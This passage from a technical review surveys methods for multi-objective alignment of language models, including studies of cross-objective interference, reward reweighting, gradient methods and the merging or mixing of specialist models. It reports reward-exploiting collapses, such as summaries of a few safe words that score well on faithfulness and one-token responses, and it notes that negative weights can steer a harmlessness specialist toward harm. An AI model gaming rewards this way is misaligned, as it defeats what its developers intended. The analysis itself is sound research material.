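Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine existing methods on language models. Five combine the rewards: an equally weighted sum, a Lagrangian method with floors, a smoothed Tchebycheff formula, PAMA, and dynamic reward weighting, which changes the weights during training. The other four are MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. The study covers six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but not every combination of dataset and model.

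Their subject is cross-objective interference, in which training on a combined score improves some objectives while another declines. By their definition, an objective suffers interference if it meets two conditions:

1. It falls from its peak by more than 15% of its observed range, and by more than a noise threshold based on its typical change between evaluations.
2. At least one other objective improves after that peak.

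An objective can therefore end far above its starting value and still count. Lu and Jiang chose the 15% threshold after seeing the results. Training on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while the joint runs they compared it with lost 23% to 45%.

The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three rewards, each 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required the right final answer, the clarity reward required visible steps, and the conciseness reward required a response shorter than the average training response so far. The conciseness standard therefore became stricter as responses got shorter.

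Lu and Jiang ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum showed interference, PAMA failed to learn, and the other eight methods improved all three objectives. When they repeated the runs with GRPO, the pattern was similar, and interference occurred in 21 of 30.

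To check whether reinforcement learning was simply unstable, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training objective | Final accuracy | Accuracy drop from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.02 | – | 0.03 | 1.00 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
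| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone ended with much higher accuracy after a smaller drop, so most of the decline comes from adding the other objectives. The test set had only 100 problems, so the highest score among many evaluations is partly luck, but this affects both kinds of training.

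It is less clear whether the decline is a failure. With equal weights, the average of the three final scores is 0.77 for joint training and 0.68 for training on accuracy alone. The accuracy-only model would score higher only if accuracy had more than 57% of the weight. This comparison is rough because each run measures conciseness against its own average length. The decline may simply be the trade-off that equal weights imply. Still, few developers would want accuracy to fall below its starting value, even if the weighted average rose. This happened on Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT, a version already trained to follow instructions, where accuracy started at 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA.

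Larger models had the same problem. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from 0.67 to 0.51 with dynamic weighting, and that of Ministral-8B-IFT fell from 0.74 before training to 0.51 after it. But Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500. It may have avoided the drop in accuracy because its responses stopped shrinking at about 650 tokens, while those of the other large models shrank to about 100.

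The clearest collapse occurred on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The coverage reward measured how much of a reference summary the model's summary reproduced, and the faithfulness reward measured how much of the model's summary appeared in the reference. With equal weights, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79. A summary of a few safe words can score well on faithfulness and conciseness while giving the reader almost no information.

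Specialised methods didn't reliably help. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the weighted sum. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods ended at about 0.44, but their responses were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's method. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits, no method beat the weighted sum on all three objectives, and the Tchebycheff method collapsed to one-token responses.

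Conflicting gradients don't seem to be the cause. In the three models Lu and Jiang checked, the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training, so PCGrad would have left most of these gradients unchanged.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang looked for a different warning sign in the rewards themselves. Let s(y) be the combined score of response y and r(y) its reward on one objective. Consider one small training step that maximises the average of s, with a KL penalty of strength 1/η for leaving the current policy p. By the same reasoning as for the best policy in the background section, the new policy is

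p_new(y) = p(y) exp(η s(y)) / average of exp(η s).

For small η, this is approximately p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)], where s̄ is the average score. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over all responses gives the new average reward, so

change in average r ≈ η Σ p(y) r(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(r, s).

The average score on an objective rises if responses with high combined scores also tend to score well on that objective, and falls if they tend to score badly on it. With many prompts, the covariance between the two scores is averaged over the prompts.

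In their example, a prompt has only two likely responses. Suppose one is a long correct answer, with (accuracy, conciseness) rewards of (1, 0), and the other is a short wrong one with (0, 1). At weights (0.4, 0.6), the combined scores are 0.4 and 0.6. If p is the probability of the wrong answer, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

p(1 − p) × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.2 p(1 − p).

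At p = 0.5 and η = 1, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.05, and the exact formula gives a fall from 0.50 to 0.45. Each step adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the wrong answer, so accuracy is 0.12 after 10 steps and 0.02 after 20. If the developer then reversed the weights, the next step would raise accuracy by only about 0.004, because the policy would by then rarely produce the correct answer.

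For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance is

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ Var(r₁) + w₂ Cov(r₁, r₂).

The first term is never negative, so an objective declines only if the covariance term is negative and outweighs it. With a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.06, objective 1 falls at equal weights and improves once its weight exceeds 0.6. The formula also supports normalising rewards. If the program divides both rewards by their standard deviations, as GDPO does, and weights them equally, each reward's covariance with the weighted sum is proportional to 1 plus the correlation between the two rewards. That can't be negative, so neither objective should decline in a small step. This guarantee doesn't hold for three or more rewards. GDPO was not among the nine methods tested.

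#### Declines the law does not explain

The strongest support for the law in the experiments comes from helpfulness on IFEval, which Lu and Jiang measured by word count, up to 150 words. Helpfulness fell by 0.04, and its covariance with the combined score was negative for 42% of training prompts. Even in this case, the average covariance was slightly positive, so the law predicts a small improvement rather than a drop.

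The law does not account for the larger declines. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance was almost never negative. The covariance was also almost never negative on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, where the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.57 to 0.42 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, the covariance for coverage was negative for only 2% of prompts. The law also failed to predict an increase on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 despite a slightly negative average covariance.

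Lu and Jiang explain the mismatches by noting that the law describes a single step. This can't be the whole explanation, since many small improvements should add up to an overall improvement. Real updates are not infinitely small, and changing parameters for one prompt affects the answers to others. The law also applies to training prompts, whereas the reported declines are on test problems. The training set had only 300 MATH-500 problems, so the model may have overfitted them.

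They also prove a condition under which training steadily improves the combined score. This condition is harder to meet when the policy assigns low probability to the best response, which may be why some models do worse than others. Calculating the quantities in the condition takes too much computation for current models, so this explanation is untested.

### Adjusting the weights during training

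COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang built on the law, raises an objective's weight when its covariance is too low. At each step, the program does the following:

1. For every prompt, compute the covariance between each reward and the responses' advantages, after adjusting the advantages for the update and its limits.
2. Average over the batch and smooth the result over recent steps.
3. If an objective's smoothed covariance is below its target, raise its weight in proportion to the shortfall. Otherwise leave the weight alone.

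This needs no separate gradients. The table shows the effect of different accuracy targets on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, with three runs each.

| Accuracy target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
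| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The smoothed covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. It did not reach targets of 0.20 or more, so the program raised the accuracy weight at every step, which amounts to a schedule of growing emphasis on accuracy. A fair test of COVER would compare it with a fixed accuracy weight of, say, 60% or 74%. Lu and Jiang made such a comparison only on IFEval, fixing the weights at COVER's averages. COVER followed more instructions (0.714 versus 0.676) but was less helpful (0.729 versus 0.764).

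COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On MBPP, it reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. It didn't prevent the collapse on XSum, where coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, by which point its weight had risen only to 35%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but results at higher targets varied widely between runs. Another drawback for a steerable model is that COVER overrides the requested weights. A user who asked for equal weights would get a model trained with 74% of the weight on accuracy.

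Dynamic reward weighting is an earlier attempt by some of the same researchers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, describe two versions. The first is for users who have stated their weights. After each step, the program tests the model on validation data and measures how much its scores add to the hypervolume of the best models so far. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

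0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume).

The ratio between the weights stays the same, so this version controls how strongly the model learns, not which objective it favours. It should have no effect in standard GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that with GRPO and half the weight on accuracy, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 while its responses shortened from 701 tokens to 619. This difference is probably due to chance, unless their program leaves out that division. With REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 with half the weight on accuracy, but fell from 0.798 to 0.788 when the objectives were weighted equally.

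The second version is for cases without stated preferences. It uses the objectives' gradients to shift weight towards the objectives with more room to improve. Lu and colleagues found that it gave better trade-offs than fixed weights on Qwen3-8B. In the later study on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for the plain weighted sum.

PAMA did badly in both studies. On Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 0.34 to 0.38, while fixed weights gave 0.78 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues had to write their own version of PAMA because no code was public, so an error in that version could explain the low accuracy.

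### Methods that report gains

#### RACO

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply CAGrad to fixed comparison data, which avoids the noise and shifting data of reinforcement learning. Their method, RACO, computes one DPO loss per objective and uses the gradient of the weighted loss as CAGrad's starting point. Ordinary CAGrad corrects this starting point with a mixture of the objectives' gradients, which can strongly favour an objective to which the user gave little weight. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the mixture at the user's weight for that objective. If the mixture is (0.3, 0.7) and the user's weights are (0.8, 0.2), the cap gives (0.3, 0.2), so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. The cap changes the correction's direction but not its length, so it has no effect when the whole correction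 is for one objective.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO approaches a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted loss is meant to reach the same kind of point, so any advantage of RACO must come from reaching a better point or getting closer to one in the time available.

One experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Humans labelled which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one always counted as more concise. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at five weightings, RACO gave better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than weighted DPO losses or AMoPO, another method that needs no reward models. With 80% of the weight on quality, RACO was the only method that also improved conciseness on Llama.

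The measure for each objective was the average of σ(log-probability of the winner − log-probability of the loser). On a pair where the labels disagree, the two objectives' σ values add up to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Any joint improvement must therefore come from the pairs where the labels agree. RACO may have learned those pairs better, but it can't have removed the conflict on the others.

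On safety data, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of the same two baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. Across four models, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and 47% to 71% at equal weights. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, its lowest win rate was 43%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the baselines becoming more harmless by giving up much of their helpfulness.

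#### GAPO

MGDA improves every objective at the same rate. GAPO, a method by Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length to the power p before applying MGDA, so each objective improves in proportion to its gradient's length to the same power. If one gradient is four times as long as another, its objective improves four times as fast at p = 1 and 16 times as fast at p = 2. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on two datasets, using learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

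| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO beat MGDA on every measure. Both methods look for a direction that improves all objectives and differ only in how they scale the gradients, so GAPO's advantage comes from its scaling. P-GAPO, the version that accepts user weights, instead scales each gradient to length one and takes a weighted sum, without looking for a common direction.

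#### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, take almost the opposite approach to MGDA. They argue that methods which never let an objective decline can get stuck, when a temporary loss on one objective would lead to a better result overall. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, computes a separate advantage for each objective at each token. If objective k has a negative advantage but the weighted total S of the others is positive, the program multiplies the negative advantage by

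2 / (1 + exp(S / τ)).

This factor is close to zero when S is much larger than τ, so the objection has little effect on the program. The program needs only one backward pass because it works on advantages.

The factor doesn't depend on how bad the token is for objective k. Suppose a token has advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, with equal weights. A weighted sum gives −1 and makes the token less likely. With τ = 0.05, the value with the best average in Tan and colleagues' tests, Pareto-Lenient Consensus gives +0.5 and makes the token more likely. They expect this leniency to fade as training converges, but accept that it could last a long time if training is noisy. This is a serious weakness when one objective is meant to prevent harm, unless a separate floor limits the damage.

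On Llama-3.1-8B, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method received an average score of 7.49 from the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. GAPO scored 7.03, a method that puts target rewards in the prompt scored 6.49, and averaging separately trained models scored 6.18. The judge may not measure balance well, since a model trained on only one of the two rewards scored 7.13. A more direct test removed the leniency, which leaves something close to a weighted sum, and rewards then levelled off at a lower value.

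#### A test of projection by itself

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, combined gradient projection with several other changes in a system that picks out and explains terms on shopping pages. Adding only the projection to GRPO raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%. Adding only a limit on how far each update could go raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy to 72.8%. The projection's small effect is unsurprising because the method, as its equations are written, splits the summed gradient into perpendicular parts and then adds them back together, which returns the same sum.

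### Whether the results conflict

The studies with positive and negative results mostly tested different things. Lu and Jiang tested whether an objective declines during reinforcement learning, mainly with equal weights and simple rules as rewards. Chen and colleagues compared final trade-offs at several weightings after training on fixed comparisons. RACO could give better trade-offs than a weighted loss and still lose accuracy in the maths experiments, where gradients rarely conflicted. Lu and Jiang did not test RACO, GAPO or Pareto-Lenient Consensus.

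MGDA, the main method tested in both studies, did well in the experiments of Li and colleagues but had the largest accuracy drop in those of Lu and Jiang. Both results are plausible, because how MGDA balances objectives depends on the relative sizes of their gradients, which differ between tasks.

RACO's experiments come closest to Xin and colleagues' careful comparison for translation, because they test every method at five weightings. Chen and colleagues also tuned CAGrad's constant c for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so a fair comparison would require tuning a weighted loss just as carefully.

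The negative evidence is weak for helpfulness and harmlessness. The only safety dataset in Lu and Jiang's study used a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite answer to a dangerous request could score well. The model's harmlessness score was also 0.999 before training, so there was almost no room to improve it at the expense of the other objectives.

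## Combining separately trained models at the requested weights

Lee and colleagues note that if a developer trains one specialist model per objective and combines them on request, the amount of training grows with the number of objectives instead of the number of weightings. The two main ways to combine specialists are to average their parameters and to average their predictions for each token.

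### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train each specialist from the same pre-trained model and then compute

θ_w = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …,

where θᵢ is the list of all the parameters of specialist i. The result is one ordinary model, so generating text with it costs no more than usual.

Averaging the parameters of two good networks does not necessarily produce a good network. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. In an attention layer, which controls how much each token draws on the others, the scores depend on the product of two parameter matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the original and reversed matrices gives zero, so two models that behave identically can have a useless average.

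A shared starting point makes this unlikely. If the specialists stay close to it, the network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters, so averaging parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging predictions. Rame and colleagues need a property they call linear mode connectivity, which means that the merged model's score on every reward is at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Networks trained separately from scratch do not have this property.

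Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B with two summarization tasks, using one reward for completeness and one for factuality. For comparison, they trained separate models on weighted sums of the two rewards. The merged models and the separately trained models produced fronts with nearly the same shape. The researchers also measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, this area was 0.367 for merged models and 0.340 for separately trained ones. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186, respectively. In image captioning, averaging the specialists' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but took twice as much computation to run.

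These results are not guaranteed in general. Shi and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted reward may not be any weighted average of the specialists' parameters. Even when it is, the right averaging coefficients may differ from the user's weights. A developer can search for better coefficients on validation data, which requires testing many merged models but no further training.

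### Mixing next-token predictions

Shi and colleagues' own method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), leaves the specialists' parameters alone. At each step, every specialist computes its next-token probabilities, and the program picks the token s with the highest value of

π₁(s | text so far)^w₁ × π₂(s | text so far)^w₂ × …

This is the same as averaging the log-probabilities with the user's weights. The program can also rescale the products to sum to one and sample from them.

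| Requirement | Averaging parameters | Mixing predictions |
|---|---|---|
| In memory while generating | One merged model | All specialists, or one base model with a small adapter for each |
| Model evaluations per token | One | One per specialist |
| Architecture and size | Identical | Can differ |
| Starting point | Shared pre-trained model | Can differ, but the exactness result below needs a shared reference model |
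| Vocabulary | Shared | Shared |

Averaging takes less compute for a single weighting. But if users request 20 different weightings, a service needs 20 merged models or has to merge again between requests, while one set of specialists can serve all 20 if the service mixes their outputs.

#### Why mixing whole responses is exact

The formula has a stronger justification than parameter averaging. As the background section derived, the best policy for reward rᵢ is proportional to π_ref exp(rᵢ / β). If every specialist is perfect and all of them have the same reference model and the same β, multiplying their probabilities for a complete response gives

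Π πᵢ(y|x)^wᵢ ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(w₁ + w₂ + …) × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / β).

The weights sum to one, so this is the best policy for the weighted reward. In the background section's two-response example at β = 1, the helpfulness specialist chooses response A 88% of the time and the harmlessness specialist chooses it 27% of the time. Multiplying the square roots of the two specialists' probabilities for each response, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives response A a probability of 62%, the same as training at equal weights. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 57%.

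*PoEM* (2026) extends the formula to weights that do not sum to one by adding a factor of π_ref raised to the power 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + …). Doubling every weight then has the same effect as halving β, so a user could adjust the strength of the training as well as the balance. *PoEM* also emphasises that the mixture combines the rewards the specialists learned, which may differ from the rewards used to train them.

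#### Experiments with MOD

MOD combined three LLaMA-2-7B models trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At equal weights, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. It did worse at balancing harmlessness and humour than models retrained for each weighting.

Shi and colleagues also mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems, up from 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 33 to 44. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0% of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.

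Negative weights are a safety problem because anyone who can set the weights freely can use a harmlessness specialist to make a model more harmful, without any training. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 at weights of (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness to −14.88 at (5, −4). Parameter averaging at (5, −4) produced a single repeated word.

### What token-by-token mixing leaves out

The exactness result applies to complete responses, but MOD mixes one token at a time. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) illustrates the difference with two specialists and two-token responses. Both specialists choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both give the two possible endings equal probability. After 1, each gives 90% probability to a different ending.

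At equal weights, the whole-response products are:

- for each response starting with 0, 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875
- for each response starting with 1, 5/8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1875

All four responses should therefore be equally likely, and half of them start with 1. With token-by-token mixing, five eighths of responses start with 1, because both specialists assign that probability to starting with 1 and the program does not account for their different probabilities for the ending.

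The program can measure this error as it generates text. At each step, it adds up the products over all possible next tokens. The total is one if the specialists assign the same probabilities and smaller otherwise. The exact probability of a response is proportional to its token-by-token probability times ρ, the product of these totals along the response.

Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that uses this fact:

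1. Generate several responses by token-by-token mixing, and record ρ for each.
2. Start with the first response as the current one.
3. For each further response, switch to it with probability ρ_new / ρ_current, or always if this ratio is above one.
4. Return the response that is current at the end.

In the example, a second candidate lowers the probability of starting with 1 from 0.625 to 0.531, close to the correct 0.5.

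The error can be large in real models. Kurennoy and colleagues mixed a model trained for accuracy with one trained for brevity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal weights, the average KL divergence between token-by-token mixing and the exact mixture was at least 1.64, so a typical response was at least five times as likely under token-by-token mixing as it should have been. With three candidates, the correction raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. It needed about three times as many tokens, but took only 16–20% longer when the candidates were generated in parallel.

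The error was smaller for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a lower bound of 0.28 at equal weights. Using 17 candidates made responses more harmless but less helpful, and the weighted reward fell at two of the three weightings. The weighted reward can fall because the exact mixture balances reward against the KL penalty, and because real specialists are imperfect. The correction is also harder for long responses, because the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with length.

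### When the specialists never produce the best compromise

Even exact mixing depends on how well the specialists have learned the probabilities of responses they rarely give. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, show this with three possible responses. A has rewards (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.75, 0.75). At equal weights, C is the best, with a weighted reward of 0.75 compared with 0.5 for A and B. But without a KL penalty, the first specialist always gives A and the second always gives B. Both give C a probability of zero, so no mixture of their predictions can produce it.

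Shi and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. In their example, one of two possible compromises scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, the specialists are the same whichever compromise is better, so no method that uses only the specialists can identify the better one.

A KL penalty keeps some information about C in the specialists. The table shows perfect specialists at β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability.

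| Response | Rewards | First specialist | Second specialist | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 92.4% | 0.004% | 7% |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.004% | 92.4% | 7% |
| C | (0.75, 0.75) | 7.6% | 7.6% | 86% |

Each specialist gives C only 7.6% of the time, but C is the only response that is reasonably likely under both, so the mixture mostly gives C.

At β = 0.01, perfect specialists would give an even better mixture, with C almost certain. However, each specialist would produce C only about once in 70 billion samples. C appears often early in reinforcement learning, but once it becomes rare, it stops appearing in the samples and training no longer corrects its probability. Suppose each specialist ends up giving both of its losing responses a probability of one in a million. Each is then within about a millionth of the best possible score on its own objective, but their equal mixture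 produces C only 0.05% of the time, because combining the square roots of their probabilities makes A and B each a thousand times as likely as C.

#### The coverage bound

Wang and colleagues give a bound on how much such errors can cost. Suppose each specialist's KL-penalised score is within ε of the best possible for its own reward. For two objectives, the mixture's score on the weighted reward then falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

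[ w₁ × max(π₂ / π₁)^w₂ + w₂ × max(π₁ / π₂)^w₁ + 1 / p_min² ] × ε.

Each maximum is over all prompts and responses, and p_min is the lowest probability that either specialist gives to any response that matters. Small training errors remain small in the mixture if each specialist gives a reasonable probability to every response the other might produce. If one specialist gives a probability near zero to a response that the other often produces, the bound becomes very large.

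The bound shows when mixing is risky, but it is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a real system. For the imperfect specialists above, the last term alone is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or about a million, while no reward is higher than 1. The probability of a long text is usually far below one in a million, and the constant also grows quickly with the size of the model's raw scores.

### Training specialists on mixed rewards

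Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep parameter averaging but change how the specialists are trained. Their example has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best point for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), but the best point at equal weights is (2, −0.6). The two differ because r₂ falls four times as fast as r₁ when y moves away from each reward's best value, which a plain average doesn't account for.

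If the models instead train on the mixed rewards 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂, they end up at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average, (2, −0.58), has a weighted reward of −2.601, compared with −2.600 for the best possible solution and −3.5 for the average of the original specialists. Training on mixed rewards takes the curvature of both objectives into account, and the models are close to the balanced solution even before averaging.

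The program then has to convert the user's weights into merging coefficients. If each model has a share b of its training weight on its main objective, the coefficient of the first model is

c₁ = (w₁ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1),

and that of the second is 1 − c₁. At b = 0.6, a request for (0.6, 0.4) gives (1, 0), which is simply the first model. A request for (1, 0) gives (3, −2), so the program has to extrapolate far beyond both models. In the example, this leads to (1, 0.06), where r₁ is −0.87, although an ordinary specialist would reach the maximum of zero. A value of b close to 0.5 therefore improves balanced requests at the expense of extreme ones.

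Mixed rewards can also help with the three-response problem. Without a KL penalty, a model trained at weights (0.7, 0.3) learns to give C, since C has a reward of 0.75 and A only 0.7. But the model trained at (0.3, 0.7) also learns to give C, so neither can serve a user who wants A.

Xie and colleagues chose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training for a fifth of the usual number of steps and comparing hypervolumes. The table shows the final hypervolumes for LLaMA-2-7B (higher is better).

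| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Some of Bone Soups' lead may come from moving the merged model further from the starting model by a tuned amount, which Rewarded Soups and MOD do not do. The table shows almost no difference between averaging parameters and mixing predictions, whereas Shi and colleagues reported a 12.8% advantage for mixing predictions. MOD's extra computation may therefore bring little benefit when the specialists share a starting point.

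### Mixing policies during training

In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, proposed mixing the specialists while they train. Their method, PRISM, uses one language model with a different learned prefix for each reward. Another prefix produces a "negative" policy, which learns responses that fail on at least one reward. The program combines the raw next-token scores, called logits, as

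α₁ × logits₁ + α₂ × logits₂ + … − γ × negative logits,

with the α values adding up to 1 + γ. The mixture generates all the training responses, and each prefix learns from them using its own reward. This should reduce the coverage problem, because a compromise that the mixture produces becomes training data for every specialist.

The title overstates the difference from mixing rewards. The ideal mixture is the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for the failures, by the same derivation as before. Any advantage must therefore come from the penalty or from easier training. The prefixes share one model, so the objectives' gradients can still conflict in that model.

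Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO applied to the sum or product of the rewards. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave a correct answer in the required format 28.4% of the time with PRISM and 9.6% with the best alternative. Most of this gap came from the format, which was right 81.3% of the time compared with 27.7%, while accuracy alone was 33.0% compared with 30.8%. The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-3B, which gave a correct answer in the required format 28.6% of the time compared with 27.5%.

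PRISM scored highest for helpfulness and harmlessness on all three datasets, but its lead in the average score was only 0.04 to 0.15 points. On a tool-calling benchmark, it reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. Removing the negative policy lowered PRISM's accuracy to 52.8%, and letting each prefix generate its own training responses lowered it to 52.5%.

To test steering, Liang and colleagues raised one α at a time from 0.25 to 0.55. Each time, the measure corresponding to the raised α was higher than in the other two settings. They did not compare PRISM with Rewarded Soups or MOD, so it remains unclear whether mixing during training is better than mixing afterwards. At every token, PRISM also needs one model evaluation per reward plus one for the negative policy, although these can run in parallel.

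### When mixing is the sensible choice

Mixing makes the most sense when the specialists already exist or the objectives change often, because adding an objective takes one new training run, without retraining the other specialists. If the only aim is to steer between two objectives, mixing may not save any training time, because Lee and colleagues' conditioned model took about as long to train as a single specialist.

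Parameter averaging is the natural first choice for specialists with the same architecture and starting point because it takes less computation to run. Mixing predictions is worth the extra computation when the models differ in size or were trained from different starting points, or when many users need different weightings at once.

Before relying on either method, a developer can sample responses from each specialist and score them on every objective. If good compromises appear regularly, mixing has a chance of working. If they almost never appear, the developer should train with a stronger KL penalty, train on mixed rewards, or use a conditioned model trained on intermediate weightings.

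Some services need only a few presets, such as "cautious", "balanced" and "direct". A policy trained for one weighting is often nearly optimal for similar ones. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a small set of policies that contains a near-optimal choice for every weighting, within a tolerance the developer sets. The policies can be separately trained models or fixed settings of a mixture, and the developer can test each one before release.

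## Training one model that takes the weights as input

Specialist models never train on the intermediate weightings that many users will request. A conditioned model takes the weighting as an input and trains on many weightings in a single run. Designs differ mainly in whether the weighting enters through small adjustments to the network's features, through the text of the prompt, or through the network's parameters.

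### Loss-conditional training

The general recipe comes from image models. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, in *You Only Train Once*, proposed training one model on a whole distribution of losses. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. Draw a random weighting w.
2. Feed w to a small conditioning network, which adjusts the main network.
3. Run the main network on the example and compute the loss w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … with the same w.
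4. Update both networks together.

After training, the user chooses w, and the program no longer computes the loss. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) applies the method to classification with rare classes and, during training, draws a single w for each batch of examples.

The adjustment in step 2 is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. It rescales and shifts the numbers x that a layer produces:

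new x = scale(w) × x + shift(w).

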